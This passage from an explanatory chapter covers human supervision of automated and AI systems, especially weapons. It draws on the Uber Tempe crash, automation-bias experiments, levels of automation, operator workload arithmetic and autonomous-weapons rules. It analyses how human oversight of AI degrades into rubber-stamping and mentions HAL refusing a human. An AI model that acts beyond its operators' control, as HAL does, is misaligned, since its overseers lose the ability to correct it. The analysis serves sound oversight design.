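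The death of Elaine Herzberg shows what a lapse can cost. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, and a single operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

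| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at later moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to act |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
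| 0.02 | She begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car covered nearly 100 metres while the operator was looking down. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software did not brake hard at the end because Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay planned braking for one second, so that false alarms would not cause extreme manoeuvres. It alerted the operator during that second, so the design relied on her most when she had the least time to react.

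According to *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, investigators estimated that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid her. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors. The operator had been supervising the car for only about 19 minutes on that trip, so it is not safe to assume that an operator will stay attentive for half an hour.

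The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and called it a typical effect of "automation complacency". Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that this term places the fault in the operator's mind. He points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers the loss of vigilance inevitable. That probably excuses too much, because the operator chose to look at a television show. But Uber had made such a choice more likely and more dangerous by removing the second operator from its cars, switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, and rarely checking the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

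Those recordings showed the operator looking away from the road for 34% of the trip, and 23 times in the last three minutes, or about once every eight seconds. A supervisor should look for this sign. Tempe is only one case, though, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road.

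### Loss of situation awareness

An operator can look at the right screen and still not understand what is going on. Situation awareness means knowing what state the machine and its surroundings are in and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to form predictions and partly make decisions. An operator who has only monitored an automated plant hasn't done this when an alarm sounds, so he must either act on minimal information or first work out what is happening, which he may not have time to do.

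Researchers call such a person "out of the loop", even if the machine formally waits for his approval. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley et al., participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. The researchers then made the program fail. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure, and how much control they had kept before it made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

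A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with seventeen others that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation with each outcome. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rises with automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent relation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
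|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to improve results in normal operation and worsen them after a breakdown. The trade-off looked much steeper when the machine went from presenting information to choosing the action. At that step, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. This figure appeals to designers because it suggests where to limit automation, but only two of the experiments behind it measured takeovers.

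The results also vary from one experiment to the next. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested degrees of control between fully manual and fully automatic, and its participants had better situation awareness with more automation (a correlation of +0.60 in the pooled data). Most of the eighteen experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system, because they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. The general direction of the findings is credible, since it fits both Bainbridge's reasoning and the accidents, but nobody should use these correlations to estimate how slowly a missile crew would react.

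In the 1995 experiment, situation awareness and takeover performance both fell sharply with automation (−0.84), but participants' reported workload did not change significantly. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on operators' complaints to reveal the problem, and can learn more by asking them what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Operators who have to study the screen before answering would need the same time in an emergency.

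### Automation bias

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, where operators miss a problem because the system didn't alert them, and errors of commission, where they act on the system's wrong advice. Most recent experimental evidence concerns errors of commission.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most test rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after they had given their own, and they could then keep theirs or switch.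 The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel they understand it but not enough to know its limits. The results followed that pattern. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most.

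That curve is only a rough measure of automation bias, though, because it counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly.

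*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up, comes closer to the military case. It compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

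This is encouraging, but it does not show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but neither that knowledge nor their practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line effect of knowledge, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier curve. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, so the study did not test how they would act in combat.

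The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. That number is hard to believe, because the AI was right in about half the trials, so participants would have had to reject nearly all of its correct advice. The count probably includes people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

Cadets switched more often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were trusting a label that had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the researchers decided that at random.

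A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that this bias caused more errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Haste probably adds to the problem. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, an AI tool for finding targets, to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. People are likely to spend less time checking that information unless somebody sets aside part of the saved time for it.

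A supervisor should be suspicious of an operator who never disagrees with the machine, though this alone proves little, because operators should often agree with an accurate machine. A stronger warning sign is an operator who cannot name any evidence for a decision except the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have named any other evidence.

### Confusion about the machine's mode

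A mode is a setting that changes how the machine responds to the same input. Suppose the sergeant's patrol drone has a manual mode, in which pushing the stick forward makes it fly forward, and a follow mode, in which the same push makes it close in on the person it is tracking. A sergeant who understands both modes but wrongly thinks the drone is in manual mode can still send it at that person by pushing the stick forward.

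Endsley, who specialises in situation awareness, gives the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew ordered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, but they may have meant to order an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered the right digits in the wrong mode. At an assumed ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, a 3.3-degree descent would lose 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet a minute, which is about a quarter of the rate they ordered.

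Endsley calls this only a possible explanation. Mode confusion is also harder to separate from the other mechanisms than the example suggests, because researchers often count mode errors as evidence of lost situation awareness. But mode confusion has a separate cause in the design of the controls. A machine that changes mode by itself, or shows its mode in a corner of the display, makes errors more likely even when the operator is alert. The order to ready the Patriot launchers near Karbala shows how the same confusion can affect an officer who never touches the controls.

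Surprise is the usual sign that operators are confused about the automation. They ask one another what the machine is doing, or repeat a command because the first one had an unexpected effect. Two people at neighbouring consoles may also give different answers when asked which mode is active. A supervisor should treat these incidents as near misses, because the same confusion can return when there is less time to resolve it.

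### Decay of manual skill

Operators who take over must also still have the manual skills for the work. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made the fewest possible adjustments and brought the output smoothly and quickly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target.

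People fail partly because a plant takes time to respond to their adjustments. A skilled operator knows roughly how far to turn a control and when to stop. An unskilled one has to wait for the result, sees that he has gone too far, and overcorrects. He then can't tell whether the next swing comes from the fault or from his own last correction. Bainbridge argued that the ability to judge the timing and size of adjustments is among the first to deteriorate without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner.

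The studies compared experienced people with inexperienced ones. They did not follow the same people as they lost practice, so they show how people perform without skill but not how many months it takes to lose it.

Knowledge also decays, because people recall most easily what they use often. The loss can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. A plant might therefore look safe while its first operators stayed and become more dangerous when they retired, even if the machine did not change.

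Operators sometimes notice that they are losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She saw this partly as a matter of pride, since skilled workers know that they can take over if they have to. It may also be a sign that operators are getting too little practice, though a commander might see only indiscipline. Overcorrection under manual control is a more direct sign, and reluctance to take control at all may be another.

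### What learning adds

Operators can learn the habits of a conventional machine, but this is harder with a learning machine because its errors often do not resemble human ones. Uber's system at first classified Herzberg, a woman with a bicycle, as a car. A tired driver might have seen her late or misjudged her speed, but would be unlikely to make that mistake. Operators who expect the machine to make human mistakes will therefore look for the wrong faults.

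The errors can also be harder to spot. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of language models that cite nonexistent articles and credit them to real authors or journals. In 2026, Kahn and colleagues still describe AI errors as often plausible rather than obvious. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Software that learns its own criteria from data seldom meets that condition.

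Updates add a further difficulty. Suppose an operator has watched a recognition system make 1,000 identifications without an error. If the system has not changed and the cases are independent, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that record is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.003, or three errors in a thousand. After an update, the record describes software that is no longer running. The new version may be better on average but worse at recognising one kind of vehicle, and the operator cannot tell from experience which kind. The old record still applies if the developer can show that the update did not change recognition, but an operator can rarely judge that from the console. Meanwhile, he has learned from a long run of correct answers to stop checking.

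The aircraft survey did not test this statistical argument, because its participants met an unfamiliar adviser and received no update. The cadets' response to the "thoroughly tested" label still makes the risk plausible, because such a label can easily stay on a system after its software has changed.

### Could better automation make the supervisor unnecessary?

One objection to this evidence is that if people supervise so poorly, engineers should improve the machine until it needs no supervisor. The Tempe crash gives this objection some support. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not depend on a bored operator, and the NTSB found that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. Uber made the system available again after the crash.

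A partial improvement can make things worse, however. The accident rate depends on how often the machine fails and on how often the person then fails to rescue it. If *p* is the chance of a failure and *r* the chance of a rescue, the chance of an accident is *p* × (1 − *r*). The numbers below are invented, and assume that operators of the two more reliable machines have lost most of their ability to intervene:

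| Machine | Failures in 10,000 missions | Share rescued | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails often, practised operator | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Fails less often, unpractised operator | 33 | 10% | 30 |
| Rarely fails, unpractised operator | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The middle machine fails a third as often as the first but has 50% more accidents. The most reliable machine is the safest of the three, although its operator is nearly useless. The objection is therefore right about very reliable machines but wrong about those in between, which are reliable enough that operators stop paying attention but still need them. With these numbers, an unpractised operator is acceptable only when the machine fails on fewer than about 22 in 10,000 missions.

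Bainbridge did not want a person in every position. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she thought it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not be built. Operators are useful when they can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what has happened.

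From her reasoning and the accidents, one can state when a machine can do without a human rescuer:

- The machine, or a separate device, reliably detects its failures, including failures of the alarm.
- It can reach a safe state by itself.
- It works in the conditions in which somebody measured its failure rate, with the same software.

A warehouse robot that stops when it touches something may well meet all three conditions. An aircraft in flight does not meet the second, because it cannot stop in mid-air. Nor does an air-defence battery, because shutting itself down leaves the people it protects exposed. Weapons also have trouble meeting the third, because an enemy will try to create situations that the testers never saw.

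Even a machine that meets all three may still have a human supervisor. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component, and somebody may also have to answer for the use of force. An organisation that keeps a supervisor only for such reasons should not count on that person to catch the machine's faults.

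## Deciding what the human decides and how many machines one person can run

An organisation that expects its supervisor to catch faults must give that person decisions he has the means to make. The designers Bainbridge described left the operator whatever they could not automate. A planner can instead list the decisions in the task and assign each one to a person or machine that has the information and time to make it. He then provides points at which a person can still change what the machine is doing.

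### Listing and assigning the decisions

With the armed version of the sergeant's patrol drone, whether to fire looks like the only decision that matters. But several earlier decisions determine what the sergeant knows when he has to make it. The times here are invented, and a real planner would have to measure them:

| Decision | Who has the information | Time available | Who decides | How a person can change course |
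|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the drone patrols, and until when | The officer, who knows where friendly patrols will be | Hours | Officer | Redraw the boundary or recall the drone |
| Which route gives a better view | The drone | Seconds | Drone | The sergeant steers it away |
| Whether a shape is a person | The drone, and the sergeant through another camera | 30 seconds | Drone proposes, sergeant confirms | He rejects the label |
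| Whether that person is a threat | The sergeant, once he has radioed the guardroom | 2 minutes | Sergeant | He holds the drone back and sends a patrol |
| Whether to fire | The sergeant | 2 minutes | Sergeant, within the officer's limits | He can cancel until the shot, but not after it |

The officer has hours to think but cannot see the man at the fence, while the sergeant can see him but has two minutes. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call the officer's kind of control prior control and the sergeant's real-time control. They recommend making decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For example, the officer could keep friendly patrols away from the northern side of the fence until dawn, which would spare the sergeant his hardest question.

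They also propose that people make every decision that affects human values, and that machines may only carry out such decisions. They admit the boundary is blurred. A guided torpedo carries out a decision somebody made when launching it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship has more room for error, and an unmanned boat that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat has more still. In practice, a planner has to ask how much interpretation an order leaves to the machine.

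Assigning a decision to a person does not help if he cannot make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver then takes the blame for a design that never gave him a chance, a situation that researchers call a "moral crumple zone". A NATO working group, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* cites, listed five things that a person needs for meaningful control:

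- freedom of choice
- the ability to affect what the system does
- time to do so
- enough understanding of the situation
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado arguably had the first three, but they lacked the fourth and fifth. By this test they did not have meaningful control, even though a human decided to fire.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes how the command is testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Staff watch the agents do routine work, and a governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October 2026 the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all the work still had a human in the loop. Watching first is sensible because the board can judge an agent by what it did, not only by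 what its developer promised.

However, Eubank also said that an agent can finish in two days what took a support officer six months. If checking that work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the check takes about 18 days, nine times as long as the agent took. The board will therefore be under pressure to let agents work alone, whether or not their record justifies it.

### Levels of automation and their limits

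Engineers have long used a scale to describe such assignments. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the best-known version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
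| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
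| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A person at level 5 is in the loop, and a person at level 6 is on the loop. HAL reaches level 10 when it refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought a single number was too coarse to describe a whole system. They divided the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer would pick a provisional level for each function and ask how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The patrol drone might gather and analyse images at level 7, propose a target at level 4 and fire only at level 5.

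A high level of automation in one function can make a low level in the next almost meaningless. The Tornado crew approved their shot at level 5, but they based that approval on the computer's analysis.

The scale also leaves out time. Level 5 covers both an operator who has two minutes and a second camera to check a shot before approving it and one who has three seconds, which allows hardly more than a reflex. The scale also doesn't show what the person and the machine need to tell each other. The National Academies committee complains that people have misread the levels to mean that any control the machine gains is control the human loses. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop designing around levels of autonomy, partly because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its work with the operator. The scale is still a convenient shorthand for a single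 decision, as long as the planner writes the available time beside it.

### A time budget for an incoming missile

Suppose a missile will hit a base 50 seconds after the radar detects it. The computer needs 8 seconds to classify it, and an interceptor needs 22 seconds to reach it. The time left for a human decision is

50 − 8 − 22 = 20 seconds

If an operator needs 12 seconds to judge a track, he has 8 seconds to spare when only one appears. If two appear together, he needs 24 seconds and decides on the second one 4 seconds too late. These times also assume he is already looking at the screen. If a long, quiet watch has dulled his attention and he notices the alarm 9 seconds late, he has 11 seconds left, which is too little to judge even one track properly.

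Better equipment helps a little. Either cutting classification from 8 seconds to 4 or detecting the missile 4 seconds earlier gives just enough time for two decisions. A third track would need 36 seconds. Beyond that, the planner has to change who decides, when they decide, or how hard the decision is.

He can add operators. Two operators can judge one track each in 12 seconds, which leaves 8 seconds to agree on who takes which. But ten simultaneous tracks would need ten operators, who would have more trouble dividing up the tracks. If they all rely on the same radar, they also don't provide ten independent checks.

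A commander can instead authorise engagements in advance. He might permit the system to fire for the next hour at anything that comes from the sea above a certain speed, with a limit on the number of shots. This removes the 12 seconds from the time budget. It also shifts the risk of error to when he writes the criteria, as with Patriot's automatic mode. If they are too broad, the system can fire at any aircraft that meets them. An operator can keep a veto, but he will seldom have time to use it on more than one or two tracks.

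The planner can also restrict the airspace. If friendly aircraft stay out of the sector from which missiles would come, a track there is much more likely to be hostile. Suppose two missiles arrive on a day when 1,000 friendly aircraft cross the sector, and the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. It will report about one false track and two real ones, so 67% of its alarms will be correct. If only ten friendly aircraft cross, it will report an average of 0.01 false tracks, and 99.5% of its alarms will be correct. The operator may also decide faster. If each decision takes 8 seconds instead of 12, one operator can judge two tracks in 16 seconds.

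Setting up a restricted zone is the best first step because it improves the evidence, while advance authorisation and extra operators only change who acts on it. Advance authorisation is also safer inside such a zone. However, pilots lose the use of that airspace, and a damaged or lost aircraft may stray into it when its crew cannot explain by radio.

### How many machines one operator can run

With several machines, the limit is usually how long each can do without attention. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, called the number of robots that one person can run "fan-out". Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. The formula is

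machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each of the sergeant's drones can operate without him for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of his time, the formula gives 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7 drones. After he has dealt with one drone, he has 90 seconds to deal with the other six, at 15 seconds each, before the first needs him again.

Seven is an upper limit, because it leaves him with no free time at all and assumes that the drones ask for help in perfect rotation. Real drones would sometimes ask together. The next table assumes that both times vary at random around the same averages (technically, that they are exponentially distributed) and that the sergeant helps the drones in the order in which they ask:

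| Drones | Share of time the sergeant is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 53% | 41% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 53% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 24 seconds |

When the sergeant runs seven drones, a drone waits on average longer for his help than he takes to give it. This may not matter if a waiting drone circles with its camera on, but it matters a great deal if the drones are armed and he is on the loop, with 20 seconds to veto a shot. The average wait is then longer than the veto period, so many shots will go ahead before he has looked at them.

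Switching between drones reduces the number further, and so do surprises such as fog. After each switch, the sergeant has to remember what the new drone was doing. If this takes 10 seconds, the interaction time is 25 seconds and the formula gives 4.6, or four whole drones. If fog also halves the neglect time to 45 seconds, the formula gives 2.8, or two drones. Fog affects all the drones at once, so they all need more help at the same moment, but the formula treats their problems as unrelated.

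Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested this objection in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation of unmanned aircraft. When they included the time that aircraft spend waiting because the operator is reorienting, is busy with another aircraft or has not noticed a problem, their predictions of how many aircraft one person could control fell by up to 67%. The largest delays came from problems that the operator had not noticed. Even for a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. The percentages are specific to their simulation, but the ranking of the causes is useful. A planner who wants one person to control more machines should first make it obvious which machine needs help, and then try to shorten each interaction.

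He should also measure both times in difficult conditions, such as bad weather or with a tired operator. A demonstration of seven drones in clear weather with a fresh operator shows how many the operator can run when little goes wrong and he has to intervene least.

### Does adding a human improve the result?

The US Air Force has published some striking figures on this. In 2025 it ran DASH 3, the third in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six industry teams and one Air Force team brought planning software to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators tried it out. The software drew up courses of action, such as several possible routes for a bomber together with the refuelling and air-defence suppression that each would need. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports the results as the programme's lead, Colonel John Ohlund,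 gave them:

| | Time for courses of action | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| Humans | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The programme reported its own results. DVIDS does not say how many plans there were, who judged them or whether the judges knew which were machine-made. The 97% is the best software's result, while the human figure seems to be a typical one. The comparison also left out some difficulties of real operations. For instance, the software did not have to handle weather data, because staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. An American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", a good start for people to build on.

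Even at face value, the figures compare a machine with people and don't show whether a machine with a human reviewer does better than the machine alone. Suppose the machine produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and a reviewer judges nine plans in ten correctly. He will catch about 2.7 of the three bad plans, but he will also reject about 9.7 good ones. Of the plans he approves, 99.7% are viable, up from 97%. But only 90% of his verdicts are correct, whereas accepting every plan would be correct 97% of the time. Losing ten good plans hardly matters if the commander needs only one, but the reviewer does more harm than good if each rejection means that nobody responds to an attack.

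The best general evidence on combining people with AI is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where participants made decisions. Results looked more promising when they created something, such as text.

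How well a person and an AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Apparently, people who were better than the AI could tell when to take its advice, while people who were worse overruled it at the wrong times.

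If this pattern holds for military planning and the DASH 3 figures are right, letting people overrule the software plan by plan could make its output worse. Both assumptions are uncertain. The experiments mostly covered civilian tasks without an enemy trying to fool the AI, and very few assigned the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. They are therefore evidence against asking a person for a second opinion on everything, but not against having the sergeant decide only the questions on which he knows something the drone does not.

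Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay in the college's online journal War Room. The page is now dated September 2026, but readers' comments on it cite articles from 2024, so the essay probably predates DASH 3 and does not respond to it. The title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

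Hill and Gerras expect the same of officers who must approve decisions at machine speed. Decisions pile up, and the officers find ways to clear them:

- They bundle many small decisions into one approval. The officer is formally in the loop but in practice on it.
- They defer to the machine. A user of Lavender, an AI system with which Israel reportedly chose bombing targets in Gaza, said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval".
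- They change the settings without permission, for example by letting the machine handle more cases alone or by cutting the information that it shows them.

They conclude that armed forces will probably end up with machines that kill without human intervention, and that a machine built to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a hurried human.

The account of how people behave under pressure is convincing, and it fits both the research on automation bias and the arithmetic of queues. But the conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can slow the rate at which decisions arrive, which is much less true of a list of people to bomb than of incoming missiles. According to another officer whom Hill and Gerras quote, 36,000 more targets were waiting in Lavender, but a target on a list does not arrive in 50 seconds. Commanders chose the pace, and they could have chosen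 fewer targets and more time for each.

Two readers replied to the essay. One objected that the AI may fail in cases its training data did not cover, or when jamming makes a weapon miss and the system does not detect the miss. He added that Hill and Gerras never consider whether the human decision-makers had the right training. The other asked whether governments would use such machines to shift blame onto them. Neither offers data, but both objections are fair. The first also applies to DASH 3, which shows good machine plans only for the scenarios its organisers wrote.

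Van Diggelen and colleagues, although they were not replying to Hill and Gerras, offer a more practical alternative in advance authorisation. This also bundles decisions, but the commander does it openly, before the rush, and within limits he has had time to consider. If officers are going to approve fifty engagements at once anyway, it is better that they do so beforehand, with time to study a map, than when fifty alarms are on the screen.

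### Teammate or tool

Armed forces increasingly call such arrangements human-machine teams, but researchers disagree about the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument the National Academies committee summarises, thinks calling a machine a "teammate" will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers words such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves its user's goals and the user stays in control.

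The committee rejected his advice but accepted much of his reasoning. It defined a team by interdependence. A soldier depends on his helmet, but the two are not a team because the helmet does not depend on him or adapt to what he does. A search dog does both, and armed forces have long worked with animals. Writing in about 2021, the committee conceded that the AI systems of the day were far from being good teammates. It wanted to keep the word as a standard for designers, and it denied that a teammate must have equal authority or responsibility.

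Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, expect autonomous systems to become team members in a functional sense, because armies will depend on them as much as on soldiers. They interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one civilian expert, but the interviews covered what officers believed and could not show whether such teams work. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, are more cautious. They attribute the idea's popularity to the growing number of robots on the battlefield, the hope that autonomy will spare soldiers from danger and overload, and the need to keep people near machines that still fail in surprising ways. In his preface, Ladetto doubts that "team" is the right word, because it normally implies solidarity and effort for the others' sake.

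Both sides want a human in charge, so they disagree mainly about how the word "team" affects designers and operators. It helps designers because it makes them ask what the drone must tell the sergeant and what he must tell the drone. But it may lead operators to expect the drone to behave like a human teammate, who would mention that he was confused or that his orders made no sense. A drone will do so only if somebody has built that in. The word could also raise trust for no good reason, as the "thoroughly tested" label did among the West Point cadets, though that study did not test the word "team". It seems wiser to use the word when designing the drone but not when operating it.

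### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for every shot, and according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, neither did the 2012 edition. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from an operator.

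The directive also classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group must be something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than every aircraft of a given model. A commander who authorises fire in advance at anything fast that comes from the sea is therefore using an autonomous weapon, however carefully he made the decision.

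Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets. The missile defence in the time budget could qualify, but an armed patrol drone that picks out people and fires unless the sergeant objects could not. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones or to cyber systems, including Cyber Command's agents.

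The directive requires military departments to certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the machine's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. A service could meet the training requirement and still give a well-trained operator 20 seconds to assess two tracks.

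On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a quick revision could shorten testing or leave less room for human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a newer edition may have replaced the 2023 wording.

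Congress may also act to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision for this purpose to the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its own version in July, while Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran. As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

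The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the supervisor, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk civil systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

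These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

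## Giving orders to a machine that learns

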